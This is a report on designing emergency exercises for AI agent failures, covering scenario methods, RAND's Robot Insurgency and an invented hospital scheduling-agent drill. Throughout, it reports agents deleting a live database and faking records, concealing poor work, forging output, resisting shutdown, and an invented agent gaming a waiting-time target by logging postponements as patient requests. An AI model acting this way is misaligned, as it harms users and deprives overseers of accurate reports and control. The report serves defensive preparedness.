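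The comparison is weaker for likelihood and timing. Hallett lists 11 major epidemics and pandemics since 1889, enough for a rough estimate of how often they happen, and new diseases still tend to go through known stages. The record of serious agentic failures is too short to support an annual probability such as 3%, and nobody knows what the seventh week of a large one would look like, or whether it would last that long. Unlike a virus, an AI agent could also falsify its own test results.

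England's chief medical officer and the government's chief scientific adviser told the inquiry that a country should build general capabilities rather than write a separate plan for every disease. Health officials know from past outbreaks that these capabilities include testing, contact tracing and spare hospital beds. AI companies and governments have only a few months of incidents to base a similar list on, so their first agentic exercises may be more useful for identifying the capabilities they lack than for testing the ones they have.

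## Which methods widen the range of scenarios considered?

Breaking "other AI failure" into specific possibilities makes them seem more likely, but someone has to think of an agentic failure before it can enter an exercise program. Companies, armed forces and engineers have developed several procedures for coming up with scenarios. The evidence that these procedures change what people think about is stronger than the evidence that they change what organizations do.

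### Scenario planning at Shell

A scenario in an exercise is the story of one emergency, while a scenario in scenario planning describes a whole possible future. Planners write several of these descriptions and test their decisions against each one.

The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell made scenario planning famous in the 1970s. *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) describes how the method developed. Wack led this work at Shell from 1971 to 1981, so his account is detailed but not neutral.

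Wack first tried scenarios at Shell's French subsidiary. He took two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and France's rules on oil, and combined two outcomes for each into four scenarios. They were of little use, because they only rearranged uncertainties that managers already knew about. Shell's planners gradually arrived at a better procedure:

1. **Study the driving forces.** The planners looked at each oil-producing country's reserves and at how much extra income it could usefully spend.
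2. **Separate what is already determined from what is uncertain.** Wack's example was heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Once it has fallen, towns downstream will feel the effects within days.
3. **Write a few contrasting futures.** These should differ on the uncertainties that remain, and one should match what managers already expect.
4. **Test current plans against each future.** Managers do this themselves, because the aim is to change how they see their business.

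The first step produced the main discovery, that no country had both large oil reserves and much use for the revenue. The countries that could pump much more oil therefore had little reason to do so. The planners came to see a disruption of supply as practically certain, with only its timing and consequences uncertain. In September 1972 they showed top managers a group of scenarios in which the disruption came in 1975, though it actually came in the autumn of 1973.

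They also wrote scenarios to discredit the managers' existing view. The "three miracles" scenario set out what would have to happen for oil to stay plentiful. Companies would have to discover huge amounts of oil, producing countries would have to run down their reserves to suit their customers, and nothing could go wrong while there was no spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of finding enough oil at 30% in each region. If only three regions had to succeed, and their chances were independent, the chance that all three would succeed was 2.7% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3).

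Detailed stories usually make a combination of events seem too likely. Here the details made it seem less likely, because the planners presented them as conditions that all had to hold. An AI company could likewise list the conditions behind its belief that it can stop a misbehaving agent. Someone must notice the behavior, recognize it as serious, have the authority to stop the work, and find every running copy. The company could then rehearse the condition that seems least likely to hold.

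Wack found that managers reject a set of scenarios if all of them look alien. He therefore always included a "surprise-free" future, although he thought such futures rarely came about. Similarly, managers might be more likely to accept an exercise about a deceptive agent if it is offered alongside a phishing scenario.

The managers who saw Shell's 1972 scenarios appreciated them, but over the following months no more than a third of the company's critical decision centers really acted on them. According to strategy+business, most other companies that create such scenarios also find it hard to base real decisions on them.

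Shell's success is weak evidence for scenario planning because it is one famous case in which the planners turned out to be largely right. Harvard Business Review (2013) also argued that Shell's scenarios were never really about predicting the future, in which case the 1973 crisis was not a fair test of them.

### What scenarios do to judgment

Experiments give scenario planning some support. The decision researcher Paul Schoemaker reported in 1993 that people who had worked through scenarios tended to give wider ranges for uncertain quantities. This usually helps, because most people's ranges are too narrow. Schoemaker suggested that scenarios use people's excessive faith in detailed stories to offset their excessive faith in their own forecasts. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found in 2013 that scenario planning also reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same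 options are worded differently.

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported a serious side effect of scenario exercises. After experts worked through scenarios for the futures of countries such as Canada and Japan, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 1, which is impossible. The more open-minded experts, who were generally better forecasters, were more prone to this error, apparently because they could see how each story might come true.

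Planners can partly correct for this by scaling their probability estimates to total 100%. Suppose a team considers five futures, exactly one of which must happen, and gives each a 30% chance. The total is 150%, so dividing each estimate by 1.5 brings it down to 20%. The estimates are then consistent, but they may still be wrong. A team that uses scenarios to find candidates for an exercise could write the scenarios first and estimate probabilities in a separate step, considering all the possibilities together.

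### Britain's five AI scenarios

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* applies the method to AI. The office, which advises the British government, published the report in June 2026 to help departments test their policies.

The 2026 scenarios built on a set that the office had developed with more than 70 experts in 2023. They chose five critical uncertainties, such as how capable AI would become, and defined two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. The team removed combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For 2026, the office split one uncertainty in two, making six, and rewrote all the scenarios.

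| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | How well people control it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Agents sometimes delete files unexpectedly, or attackers hijack them, but the damage is limited |
| Open Frontier | Same as Slow Burn | Powerful open models spread widely, and attackers generally outpace defenders |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Mostly secure under shared international standards, though compliance is hard to confirm |
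| Transformation Economy | Same as Augmented Growth | Systems are generally safe, but people no longer oversee most tasks |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Systems hide their goals, resist control and run critical services |

Take-Off includes both autonomy and deception, so British officials had a government document describing such failures a month before the break-in at Hugging Face. But it sets deliberate deception in a world of superhuman AI that begins in 2029. GPT-6 Astra was already hiding its poor work on safety research in 2026, yet a planner reading Take-Off could easily conclude that deception is a problem for the end of the decade.

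The chosen uncertainties also combine, in a single "security" score, whether AI systems act as intended and how well criminals and hostile states can exploit them. A future in which AI acts as intended but criminals exploit it effectively could therefore get the same score as one in which criminals pose little threat but AI does not act as intended. An exercise planner would need a familiar scenario for the first and an agentic one for the second.

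Removing implausible combinations keeps the set manageable, but a team may discard a future merely because it looks strange. If the team recorded its reason for rejecting each of the 19 combinations, later planners could check those judgments.

The office deliberately gives no probabilities and says the real future will mix elements of all five scenarios. It encourages departments to develop narrower stories for their own work. An energy department that wanted to run an exercise would still have to decide which system fails, when and how.

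### Premortems

In a premortem, a team assumes that its plan has already failed and explains why. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) contrasts this with the usual review, in which the team discusses what might go wrong. A premortem takes about an hour and needs no special expertise.

*The premortem*, a review of the technique and its evidence, describes Klein's steps. The leader briefs the team on the plan and then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Working alone, everyone writes down possible reasons for the failure, including any that politeness or politics would normally keep them from mentioning. They take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until the group has recorded them all. The manager then uses the list to strengthen the plan. In one military project, someone who had said nothing until then pointed out that the software would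 not run efficiently on the laptops used in the field.

In a premortem of an exercise program, the leader might say, "It is December 2028. One of our AI agents has caused serious harm, and none of our exercises helped. What happened?" Having participants write their answers alone should help, because a junior engineer may know about a failure that nobody senior has mentioned.

The best-known figure for premortems comes from experiments that Mitchell, Russo and Pennington published in 1989. People who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might happen. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons, although Klein described the result as a 30% improvement in the ability to "correctly identify" them. A longer list is still useful to planners looking for candidate scenarios, provided that someone sorts it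 afterwards.

The other experiments measured different things:

| Study | Participants | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) | 178 students assessing a plan for an H1N1 flu lockdown | The premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or only cons |
| Gallop and Bischoff (2016) | 101 experienced managers and engineers, in teams | Premortem teams found more risks that experts rated both creative and plausible than brainstorming teams did |
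| Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) | 53 students in one experiment and 43 in another | The premortem lowered confidence, with no significant difference between groups and individuals |

Gallop and Bischoff's study is the most relevant, because it looked at the quality of the ideas and used professionals. The teams had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. The scenario came from a real project, and premortem teams were better at identifying unexpected problems that the project's planners had missed. But the 101 participants worked in teams of four to six, which makes only about 17 to 25 teams, so the result needs repeating.

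Studies of confidence are less useful for choosing scenarios, because a team can lose confidence in its plan without thinking of any new way for it to fail. The first experiment in *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) used a familiar problem, a university's plan to make students change their e-mail passwords after a possible security breach. The second experiment does suggest that a planner can do a premortem alone if a meeting is hard to arrange.

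A premortem may strengthen the preference for outside attackers. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports three studies and a pilot in which a total of 2,345 people predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems reduced overconfidence, but participants who did them blamed more of their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather. They were also no more likely than the others to take action to improve their results.

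These were individuals thinking about their own performance, and a company may behave differently. But if planning teams do the same, their members will blame the imagined disaster on a skilled hacker more readily than on their own agent or their own decision to keep it running. The leader could guard against this by stating in the scenario that no outsider was involved.

### Red teams and outsiders

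A red team is a group assigned to attack a plan or play the enemy. In the Millennium Challenge 2002 war game, Paul Van Riper's red team sank much of the American fleet in a way the organizers had not expected.

The red team's assignment limits what it can find. In the CSIS war game, the AI agent that played Beijing widened the players' view of Chinese attacks, but it could not have surprised them with an American agent that malfunctioned. If a red team always plays an attacker, it will add new methods of attack to an exercise program, but an attacker will still cause every failure. To cover agentic failures, the organizers would have to let the team play the organization's own AI system.

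Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found experimentally in 2001 that a person who sincerely disagreed with a group stimulated more original thinking than a person told to play devil's advocate. This is some evidence for inviting people who actually worry about a failure rather than telling a member of the security team to pretend. RAND's Robot Insurgency, the clearest agentic exercise on record, came from outside government.

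Organizations can easily ignore outsiders, however, and have done so at different stages. The Joint Staff rejected NORAD's hijacking scenario before the exercise. The controllers of Millennium Challenge restricted Van Riper once he started winning. Britain's scientific advisers on respiratory viruses had no time to consider unexpected threats because officials filled their agenda. This last kind of neglect may be the hardest to notice because nobody had to overrule the advisers.

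An organization could make outsiders harder to ignore by letting them choose the scenario for one exercise a year. Its planners could change details for safety or cost but could not reject the scenario, and they would have to record why they rejected any other proposal. These measures are untested, and outsiders may still choose a poor scenario, but one poor exercise a year would be a small loss.

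### Looking for unsafe commands instead of broken parts

Premortems and red teams depend on what their members happen to think of. Engineers can search more systematically with Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from aviation and other dangerous industries. The older fault tree method traces an accident back to failed parts, while STPA treats an accident as the result of inadequate control by the people and machines in charge of a process. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that such accidents can happen even when every component works properly.

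The method has four stages, which Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, explains for AI companies:

1. Analysts list the losses that the organization wants to avoid, and the hazards, or dangerous conditions, that could lead to them.
2. They draw the control structure, which shows who or what can give commands to whom, and what information comes back.
3. They go through every command and ask how it could become unsafe.
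4. They work out what could cause each unsafe command.

The third stage does most to widen the range of scenarios, because analysts have to consider each of the four ways a command can be unsafe, even if no one finds it likely. The table applies these four ways to the command "stop the test", using OpenAI's experience in June and July 2026 where it fits.

| How the command is unsafe | What happens | Example |
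|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | Staff see a warning and let the test run | OpenAI on June 27 |
| Giving it causes harm | An agent stops halfway through changing a live database | Invented |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | Staff stop the test after agents have attacked another company | OpenAI on July 19 |
| It lasts too long or not long enough | Staff restart the tests before they understand the behavior | OpenAI on July 7 |

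*From Silos to Systems* (2024) lists five parts of a full description of an unsafe command: who gives the command, what it is, how it goes wrong, under what conditions, and which hazard follows. A planner can turn this almost directly into an exercise. For example, "On-call staff stop a test too late, after its agents have reached the internet, and the agents attack an outside company." Planners cannot dismiss this scenario for lack of a motive, because it doesn't require anyone to intend harm.

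Sorting past events into categories is easy, so a better test of STPA is whether it reveals such problems in advance. In June 2026, a month before the break-in, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, analyzed a generic AI company whose coding agents work on its own software. One unsafe command they highlighted was ordering an AI system's shutdown only after it had produced harmful output. They gave two possible causes. Staff might recognize the danger but lose time in the company's decision procedure, or the warning might stall before reaching the person in charge. OpenAI had both problems in July. The match is encouraging, although a long list of unsafe commands is likely to include some that later occur.

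Carlucci and colleagues also used two related methods. One was to look for missing controls in AI companies' published safety frameworks and in the law. They found a named role with authority to expand a model's use but none with authority to restrict it. Companies may have filled this gap privately. An exercise would soon reveal whether they had, because at some point a player would have to ask who can order the restriction.

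With the other method, the researchers looked for ways normal work could gradually weaken good controls. For instance, a company might upgrade its agents overnight but leave its monitoring software configured for the old model. A human reviewer might read an agent's explanation of its code before the code itself, and then check only that the two agree. In both cases everyone does their job and nothing breaks, so a planner looking for attackers or faulty parts would probably miss the problem.

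The evidence that STPA prevents incidents is promising but thin. In a pilot at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects. Mylius reports that knowing about these defects earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". Google's reliability engineers have since adopted the approach more widely, according to an article published by the computing association USENIX. But the pilot concerned the reliability of Google's services rather than AI agents, and the judgment about the four incidents relied on hindsight.

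STPA has other limits. Different analysts would draw different control structures and so find different hazards. Carlucci and colleagues worked only from public documents, used language models to suggest many of their candidate causes, and did not rank the results by importance. Their method for studying gradual weakening assumes that everyone is doing their best, so it does not suit an agent that deliberately evades monitoring. An organization that fears deception could use STPA to find the points where staff depend on an agent's own reports, then consider what would happen if those reports were false.

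### A coverage table with 12 cells

These methods can produce far more scenarios than anyone could rehearse. A coverage table helps planners choose among them by showing which kinds of failure their exercises already include.

The planner picks a few features on which failures differ and makes a cell for every combination. Three features are enough for an example:

- **Cause:** an outsider, human error inside an organization, or the AI system itself.
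- **Concealment:** whether an AI system hides or misreports something without an attacker's instructions.
- **Spread:** whether the harm reaches one organization or many.

That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 cells. The table below places five of the exercises described earlier in these cells and omits those whose cause is unclear or varies.

| Cause | One organization, nothing concealed | Many organizations, nothing concealed | One organization, AI conceals | Many organizations, AI conceals |
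|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | CISA's first tabletop | FlowGPT; Taiwan war game | Empty | Empty |
| Human error | Empty | Viral Uplift | Empty | Empty |
| AI itself | Empty | Robot Insurgency | Empty | Empty |

Eight cells are empty, including all six that involve concealment. Some of the placements are debatable. FlowGPT is a borderline case of spread, and Viral Uplift combines a deliberately designed virus with an accidental release. The agents' motives in Robot Insurgency are unknown, so it might belong two columns further right. Moving it would fill one empty cell and empty another, so the total would still be eight.

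Planners can place real incidents in the same cells. Three examples fall in the bottom row, all in cells without an exercise. The Hugging Face break-in belongs in the rightmost cell, because the agents forged some of their output and the harm reached several companies. GPT-6 Astra's covert poor work belongs under "one organization, AI conceals". The assistant that tampered with a gym's booking system belongs in the first cell, since nobody reported that it hid anything.

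This comparison makes the planners look worse than it should. All three incidents come from the list of agentic failures, whereas many incidents in a sample of all AI incidents would fall in the top row. The exercises also took place, or had their scenarios settled, before these incidents became public. The comparison is still useful as it stands for someone choosing scenarios in December 2026.

Not every empty cell deserves an exercise. A planner could give priority to cells where a failure has already happened, where the response would differ from anything the organization has practiced, and where its own staff would have to act. By those standards, a company that uses AI agents might choose these two scenarios next:

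1. **AI itself, one organization, AI conceals.** An agent that checks invoices has been skipping the difficult ones and reporting them as checked. Staff see only a small rise in complaints from suppliers.
2. **Human error, one organization, AI conceals.** An engineer gives an agent too much access by mistake. The agent deletes customer records, then restores some of them from an old copy and reports that everything is in order.

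An AI laboratory would have more reason to start with the bottom-right cell, because its agents could harm many other organizations. A bank that has bought only one chatbot might reasonably leave most cells empty.

A coverage table can reveal gaps only along the features its author chose. The example omits speed, so a failure that takes four minutes shares a cell with one that takes four months. It also omits how bad the harm is and how hard it is to stop once it starts, the two dimensions Apollo Research used to sort its loss-of-control scenarios. Other useful features might be where an organization uses the AI system, what the system can do and what it is allowed to do. Each extra yes-or-no feature doubles the number of cells, so adding three would turn 12 cells into 96, far more than an exercise program could fill.

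A filled cell can also mislead planners. NORAD's drills would have filled a cell for hijacked airliners used as weapons, even though the drills relied on unrealistic assumptions. Planners could record the main assumptions of each exercise in its cell, such as whether the players could trust the logs, and change at least one of them the next time they rehearse that scenario.

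## How can an exercise include deceptive, autonomous or cascading AI failures?

An exercise about an AI agent still only rehearses an ordinary hack if the players can solve the problem by finding an attacker. RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise shows one way to avoid this, although it leaves out some of the hardest decisions.

### Inside Robot Insurgency

Smith and colleagues ran the two-hour exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, and RAND published the results that October. Each run had a different group of 11 to 14 people, 50 in total, who played members of the National Security Council. The facilitator played the national security advisor, an expert briefed the players at the start of each turn, and notetakers recorded the discussion.

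In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there are reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents, which have spread worldwide, are taking control of factories and do not communicate.

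The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed:

| Suspected culprit | Preferred response | What this meant for China |
|---|---|---|
| The Chinese government | Treat the attack as an act of war and preempt further moves, for example around Taiwan | Confrontation |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | China should ideally join |
| Uncontrolled AI agents | Lock down networks before the agents spread further | Rapid cooperation |

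The players thought these responses were incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its help. So they also looked for "no-regret" steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised and strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure.

In every run, the players wanted to shut down the most dangerous machines without shutting down everything. They didn't know which machines were vulnerable or how the government could work with the companies, some of them foreign, that made and operated them. They also lacked backups for essential services, a private channel to Beijing for discussing a rogue agent, and a quick way to analyze an AI model and trace its owner. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the communications the government would need to coordinate its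 response.

The missing plans included rules of engagement, procedures for international cooperation and a way to shut down infrastructure without causing a catastrophe. Two groups also wanted a plan for public messaging, but their members disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines.

These results are more useful as a list of questions for planners than as evidence about which response would work. No control group faced a different crisis, such as a conventional attack by a hostile state, so it is unclear which needs are specific to rogue agents. Backups and secure communications, for example, would help in any large cyberattack. RAND also selected the players, many of them for their knowledge of AI or national security. Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts and 17 were current or former officials, and one run had only one official.

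The scenario also shaped the results. The players were not told who the culprit was and were asked to discuss it, so it is unsurprising that attribution seemed important. In the second turn they were given the answer, and they never had to decide whether the evidence against the agents was good enough. Smith and colleagues made small changes to the scenario between runs, and say that players in future runs may be able to attribute the attack quickly. Comparing those runs with the first four would give some idea of how much it helps to attribute an attack faster.

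The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes an exercise that the American think tank held in Washington in April 2025. The scenario began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory. Signs of foreign interference followed, so the players, who represented US agencies and foreign governments, had to judge whether an incident had happened at all. One participant said there was "no plan, no manual" for such events. The institute's account lists the questions the teams discussed but not what they decided.

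### Warning signs, thresholds and restarts

Three frameworks for responding to a loss of control can help planners decide what to test. They concentrate on different stages of an incident.

In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no consensus on the best warning signs and no clear thresholds for declaring an emergency. They recommend that AI developers establish escalation procedures and test them in regular training exercises.

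An exercise can also help an organization set a missing threshold for declaring an emergency. After each inject, every player could privately write down whether they would declare one. If the engineers would do so after the second inject and the chief executive only after the fifth, the organization needs to settle that difference before a real incident. The European officials in the FlowGPT exercises had the same disagreement, and it used up time they needed for the response.

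For warning signs, planners can use Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, IST's framework. It borrows a method from intelligence agencies, which decide in advance what to watch for and then look for evidence that it is happening. The seven signs are:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing the wrong goal while appearing to comply
- manipulation, such as exploiting vulnerable users or working with other AI systems to get around human control
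- deception
- self-preservation, such as resisting shutdown or hiding errors
- acquiring resources without authorization
- goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that produces good results in training but not elsewhere
- drift, or a gradual decline in safe behavior

The framework also has warning levels from 0 to 5, but they can be hard to assign, as one of its own examples shows. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely reported that the deletion could not be reversed. As an isolated incident in real use, this fits level 2. But Tkeshelashvili and colleagues link it to three of their signs, and level 4 includes cases that combine three or more signs with concealment and measurable harm. The levels are meant to track overall AI risk, so a company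 would need its own version for single incidents. Asking players to assign a level to this case would quickly show how differently they read the scale.

Gruetzemacher covers what happens after responders recognize the problem. The framework distinguishes containment, which stops the harm from growing, from neutralization, which removes its cause. If responders lift containment before neutralizing the cause, the harm can grow again. An exercise that ends when someone shuts the system down therefore leaves out the decision to restart it.

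Under the same framework, a containment measure becomes justified when the harm from the incident is about as large as the harm from the measure. The framework ranks measures in three classes: class 0 affects at most one facility, class 1 restricts infrastructure such as networks and groups of data centers, and class 2 shuts down essential infrastructure such as power, possibly harming billions of people. Most organizations would rehearse only class 0. Gruetzemacher wrote the framework for catastrophes, so it fits a company's scheduling software poorly, but the rule still makes sense on a smaller scale. A more serious limitation is that the framework doesn't cover detection or explain how responders can tell an accident from an AI system working against them.

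The table lists exercise questions based on this material, along with suggested roles. The last two rows also draw on the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, which includes verifying containment before agents resume work and coordinating with affected parties.

| Stage | Question for the players | Who needs to be there |
|---|---|---|
| First odd sign | Is this something we agreed to watch for? | Staff who use the agent every day |
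| Escalation | Who declares an emergency, and on what evidence? | The manager on duty |
| Containment | What is the smallest measure that would stop the harm? | Someone who can authorize it and someone who can carry it out |
| Restart | What proof do we need that the cause is gone? | An engineer who doesn't work for the supplier |
| Notification | Who else may be affected, and who will tell them? | Legal staff and the supplier's contact |

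### Deception: reports that may be false

In most exercises, players can treat an inject from their own computer systems as true. To include deception, the controllers have to make some of the AI system's reports false and give players another way to find out what happened. It helps to prepare each report as a row in a table. This example adapts the deleted database, with invented details:

| The agent's report | The truth | How players can check | Time needed |
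|---|---|---|---|
| "The old data cannot be restored" | An intact backup exists | Ask the database company | 20 minutes |
| "All user records are present" | Thousands are fake | Phone ten of the users | 30 minutes |
| "I have made no changes since 9 a.m." | True | Read a log the agent cannot edit | 5 minutes |

The third row matters because players who find that every AI report is false will soon ignore them all. In a real incident, some of an agent's reports would be accurate and useful. The checking times matter too, because players must decide how much harm to risk while they wait for better evidence.

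The facilitator should never lie to players. Synergetic Solutions' *The Credential That Should Have Expired* (2026), a ready-made tabletop exercise about an AI agent, tells players that some reports will turn out to be wrong but the narrator will not mislead them. Without a rule like this, players may spend the session trying to outguess the facilitator.

The scenario only needs to describe what the responders see, such as two records that disagree. It should not explain how an AI system could evade monitoring, because players don't need this to make their decisions and someone else could learn it from a published scenario. The controllers also don't have to decide whether the agent "meant" to mislead anyone, since the staff would have to check its reports either way.

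### Autonomy: no attacker to find

Players will probably look for an attacker, and the controllers should let them. The search will take time and people away from containing the harm, as it would in a real incident. An observer can record how long the search lasts and when someone first suggests that the agent may be the cause.

Synergetic Solutions' scenario does this well. A 35-person company makes booking software for hotels and uses an AI agent to answer support requests. One morning the agent starts reading and changing the records of 19 customers not named in the request, using a credential that should have expired months earlier. The team has to act before it knows whether a customer tricked the agent, an outsider has its credential, or the agent malfunctioned. Only the malfunction would count as a control incident, but withdrawing the credential would be a sensible first step in all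 three cases, similar to the no-regret steps in Robot Insurgency.

The main decision is who may stop the agent and how much disruption to accept. If stopping it disrupts nothing, everyone will agree to stop it, and the exercise will not show who has the authority. The planners should therefore ask staff what work would stop and how long people could do it by hand. The players in Robot Insurgency wanted estimates like these for their emergency measures but did not have them.

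The exercise should also include a partial option, such as removing the agent's permission to change records while letting it read them. This option may disrupt the organization's work less, but it may also take longer to arrange or fail to stop the harm. Scheduling the incident for a weekend is a simple way to test whether anyone with authority is available.

### Cascades: several organizations at once

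In a real cascade, each organization sees only its own part of the failure. A single team can discuss how a failure might spread, but it will usually see the whole scenario. To recreate the partial view, planners can put teams from several organizations in separate rooms and have them share a supplier, such as the company that provides their AI agents. Each team gets its own injects and may contact the others only by phone, e-mail or another channel it would really use. The controllers keep one master timeline that shows how each failure causes the next and how long it takes.

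At least one team in the exercise should have no problem until another team acts. For example, a warehouse might work normally until a retailer switches off its ordering agent and orders stop arriving. The retailer's decision may still be right, but its staff will learn that they needed to warn the warehouse.

An exercise should also include unrelated problems, because responders to a real cascade have to work out which failures are connected. Adding them needn't make the exercise much longer. *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (2026) studied sessions in which players had about 90 minutes to rank and resolve several incidents at once.

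Some cascades will be over before anyone can meet. Gruetzemacher compares them to flash crashes, in which automated trading drives prices down within minutes. Players could not realistically stop such an event by discussion, so the controllers could announce that it has already happened and ask which automatic limit should have stopped it, who set that limit, and who may reset it. Players could also check whether their own limits fail safely, meaning that a broken limit disconnects the system.

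Getting several organizations into the same exercise is expensive. A cheaper version has one real team, with controllers playing the supplier and everyone else. It can test whether the team warns the other organizations, but not whether those organizations would understand the warning.

### An illustration: a hospital group's scheduling agent

This exercise is entirely invented for illustration. A group of three hospitals uses an AI agent to book and move appointments and to text patients. The agent needs a clerk's approval to postpone an urgent appointment. A month ago, managers asked it to shorten waiting times. A patient-transport company and a testing laboratory use agents from the same supplier, and those agents adjust automatically when the hospitals' bookings change.

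Only the controllers know that the agent is the cause and that no attacker is involved. For six days, the agent has postponed about 200 appointments a day, ten of them urgent, because shorter lists make the waiting times look better. It has recorded each change as the patient's request.

The exercise has three objectives. Staff should check the agent's account against an independent record, someone with authority should decide, within 30 minutes of hearing the options, whether to stop the agent, and the group should warn the other affected organizations within an hour of that decision. The players are a clinic manager, a booking clerk, the heads of IT and security, a senior doctor, a lawyer and the executive on duty. The transport company, the laboratory and the supplier each have a small team in another room.

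| Scenario time | Inject | Decision it forces | What an observer records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Nine heart patients are missing from the morning's list. The agent reports that all nine asked to postpone. | Is this an incident, and who is in charge of it? | When someone takes charge, and who |
| 9:30 | Two of the patients phone and say they never asked. The agent repeats that they did so by text. | Which evidence should we trust? | Whether anyone asks for the phone company's log, which the agent cannot change |
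| 10:00 | The head of security has found no intruder but wants two more hours to be sure. | Do we wait or act now? | Time spent looking for an attacker, and when someone first suspects the agent |
| 10:30 | IT can stop the agent at once, which would postpone about 90 routine appointments a day. The supplier could remove only its power to move appointments, but this would take an hour. | Who may stop the agent, and how much of it? | Who gives the order, when, and whether the written plan allows it |
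| 11:15 | Transport vehicles are arriving for patients who aren't there. The laboratory has staff waiting for samples. The supplier says no other customer has complained. | Whom do we warn, and what do we tell them? | When the organizations realize that their problems are connected |
| 2:00 | The supplier says it has fixed the agent, which reports that it has restored all 1,200 appointments. A clerk checks 50 at random and finds four still wrong. | Do we restart it, and under what conditions? | What proof the players demand, and who approves the restart |

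The 9:30 decision affects the one at 10:30. The phone company's log takes 20 minutes to arrive and shows that the agent is postponing about 200 appointments a day, including urgent ones. Players who asked for the log can weigh those postponements against the 90 routine appointments they would lose by stopping the agent, and will probably stop it. Players who didn't ask know only of nine missing patients, so stopping the agent may seem excessive to them.

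The last inject also requires the team to estimate how many of the 1,200 appointments are still wrong. Four errors in 50 is 8%, which suggests about 96, but with such a small sample the true number could easily be anywhere from about 40 to 225. The team could ask for a larger check, keep the agent off, or restart it without permission to move appointments.

The story lasts five hours but could be played in about two and a half. *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (2026) notes that injects can compress weeks of an incident into a few hours. Some injects can also include information that becomes useful only later, such as a passing mention at 9:00 that waiting times have never been better.

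The players may not follow this order. If they stop the agent at 9:30, the controllers should accept the decision, tell them about the 90 postponed appointments, and adapt the rest of the story. In *Building Resilience in Immature Organisations Against Cyber Crises Through Immersive Training* (2026), facilitators choose the injects during the exercise to work on the players' weakest skills. If the players are stuck on an obvious problem, the facilitators pause for less than 15 minutes to teach them how to approach it. Adapting the exercise this way should help beginners, but makes it difficult to compare teams. A hospital group that wants to measure progress could keep the injects at 9:30, 10:30 and 2:00 the same each time and vary the others.

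Success would mean changes to the group's plans, each with an owner and a deadline. For example:

- The duty manager at each hospital, or a named deputy, may stop the agent at any hour without asking the supplier.
- Clerks compare 20 of the agent's changes a day with the phone company's log.
- The booking software blocks the agent from postponing urgent appointments, so this no longer depends on the agent following an instruction.
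- Every clinic prints the next day's list each evening.
- The supplier must tell all its customers within an hour if it suspects a serious fault.
- After a shutdown, the agent stays off until staff have checked 200 random appointments and found no errors. A clean check of that size would suggest that no more than about 1.5% are wrong.

A team may stop the agent quickly only because an experienced IT manager happened to be in the room, in which case the group still needs to write down what that manager knew. Six months later, planners could repeat the three fixed decisions with different staff and another agent, such as one that handles bills. If the order to stop came in 10 minutes instead of 50, that would be some evidence that the new plan had helped.

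### When players reject the premise

Players may object that their agent would never act as the scenario describes, or that someone would have noticed. RAND set its scenarios 12 to 18 months in the future and kept technology and politics much as they were, so there was less for players to dispute. Basing a scenario on a real incident should help too. The hospital example resembles the case of the assistant that tampered with a gym's booking system, but the hospital's stakes are higher.

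Planners can also start from the agent's actual access. In Apollo Research's playbook, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) recommend reviewing the setting in which an AI system works, what its tools and connections would let it do, what it has permission to do, and whether a failure could spread to connected systems. If the review shows that an agent can postpone urgent appointments, a player can't easily dismiss that scenario as science fiction. Planners should change the story if the agent can't do this.

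Players will still raise some objections during the exercise. The facilitator could write each one down, ask the player to continue as if the symptoms were real, and assign someone to check the objection within a week. For example, the head of IT might insist that the software already blocks changes to urgent appointments. If a test confirms this, the organization has verified a safeguard and can write a better scenario next time. Otherwise, it has found a weakness that the head of IT did not know about.

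Players only need to accept what they see, such as missing patients and conflicting records, and can keep their own theories about the cause. This also avoids an argument about whether AI systems can deceive people. But planners should decide beforehand which features of the scenario they will not give up. If they respond to doubts by making every log reliable and identifying the faulty agent at the start, they will repeat NORAD's mistake of pairing an unusual threat with comfortable conditions.

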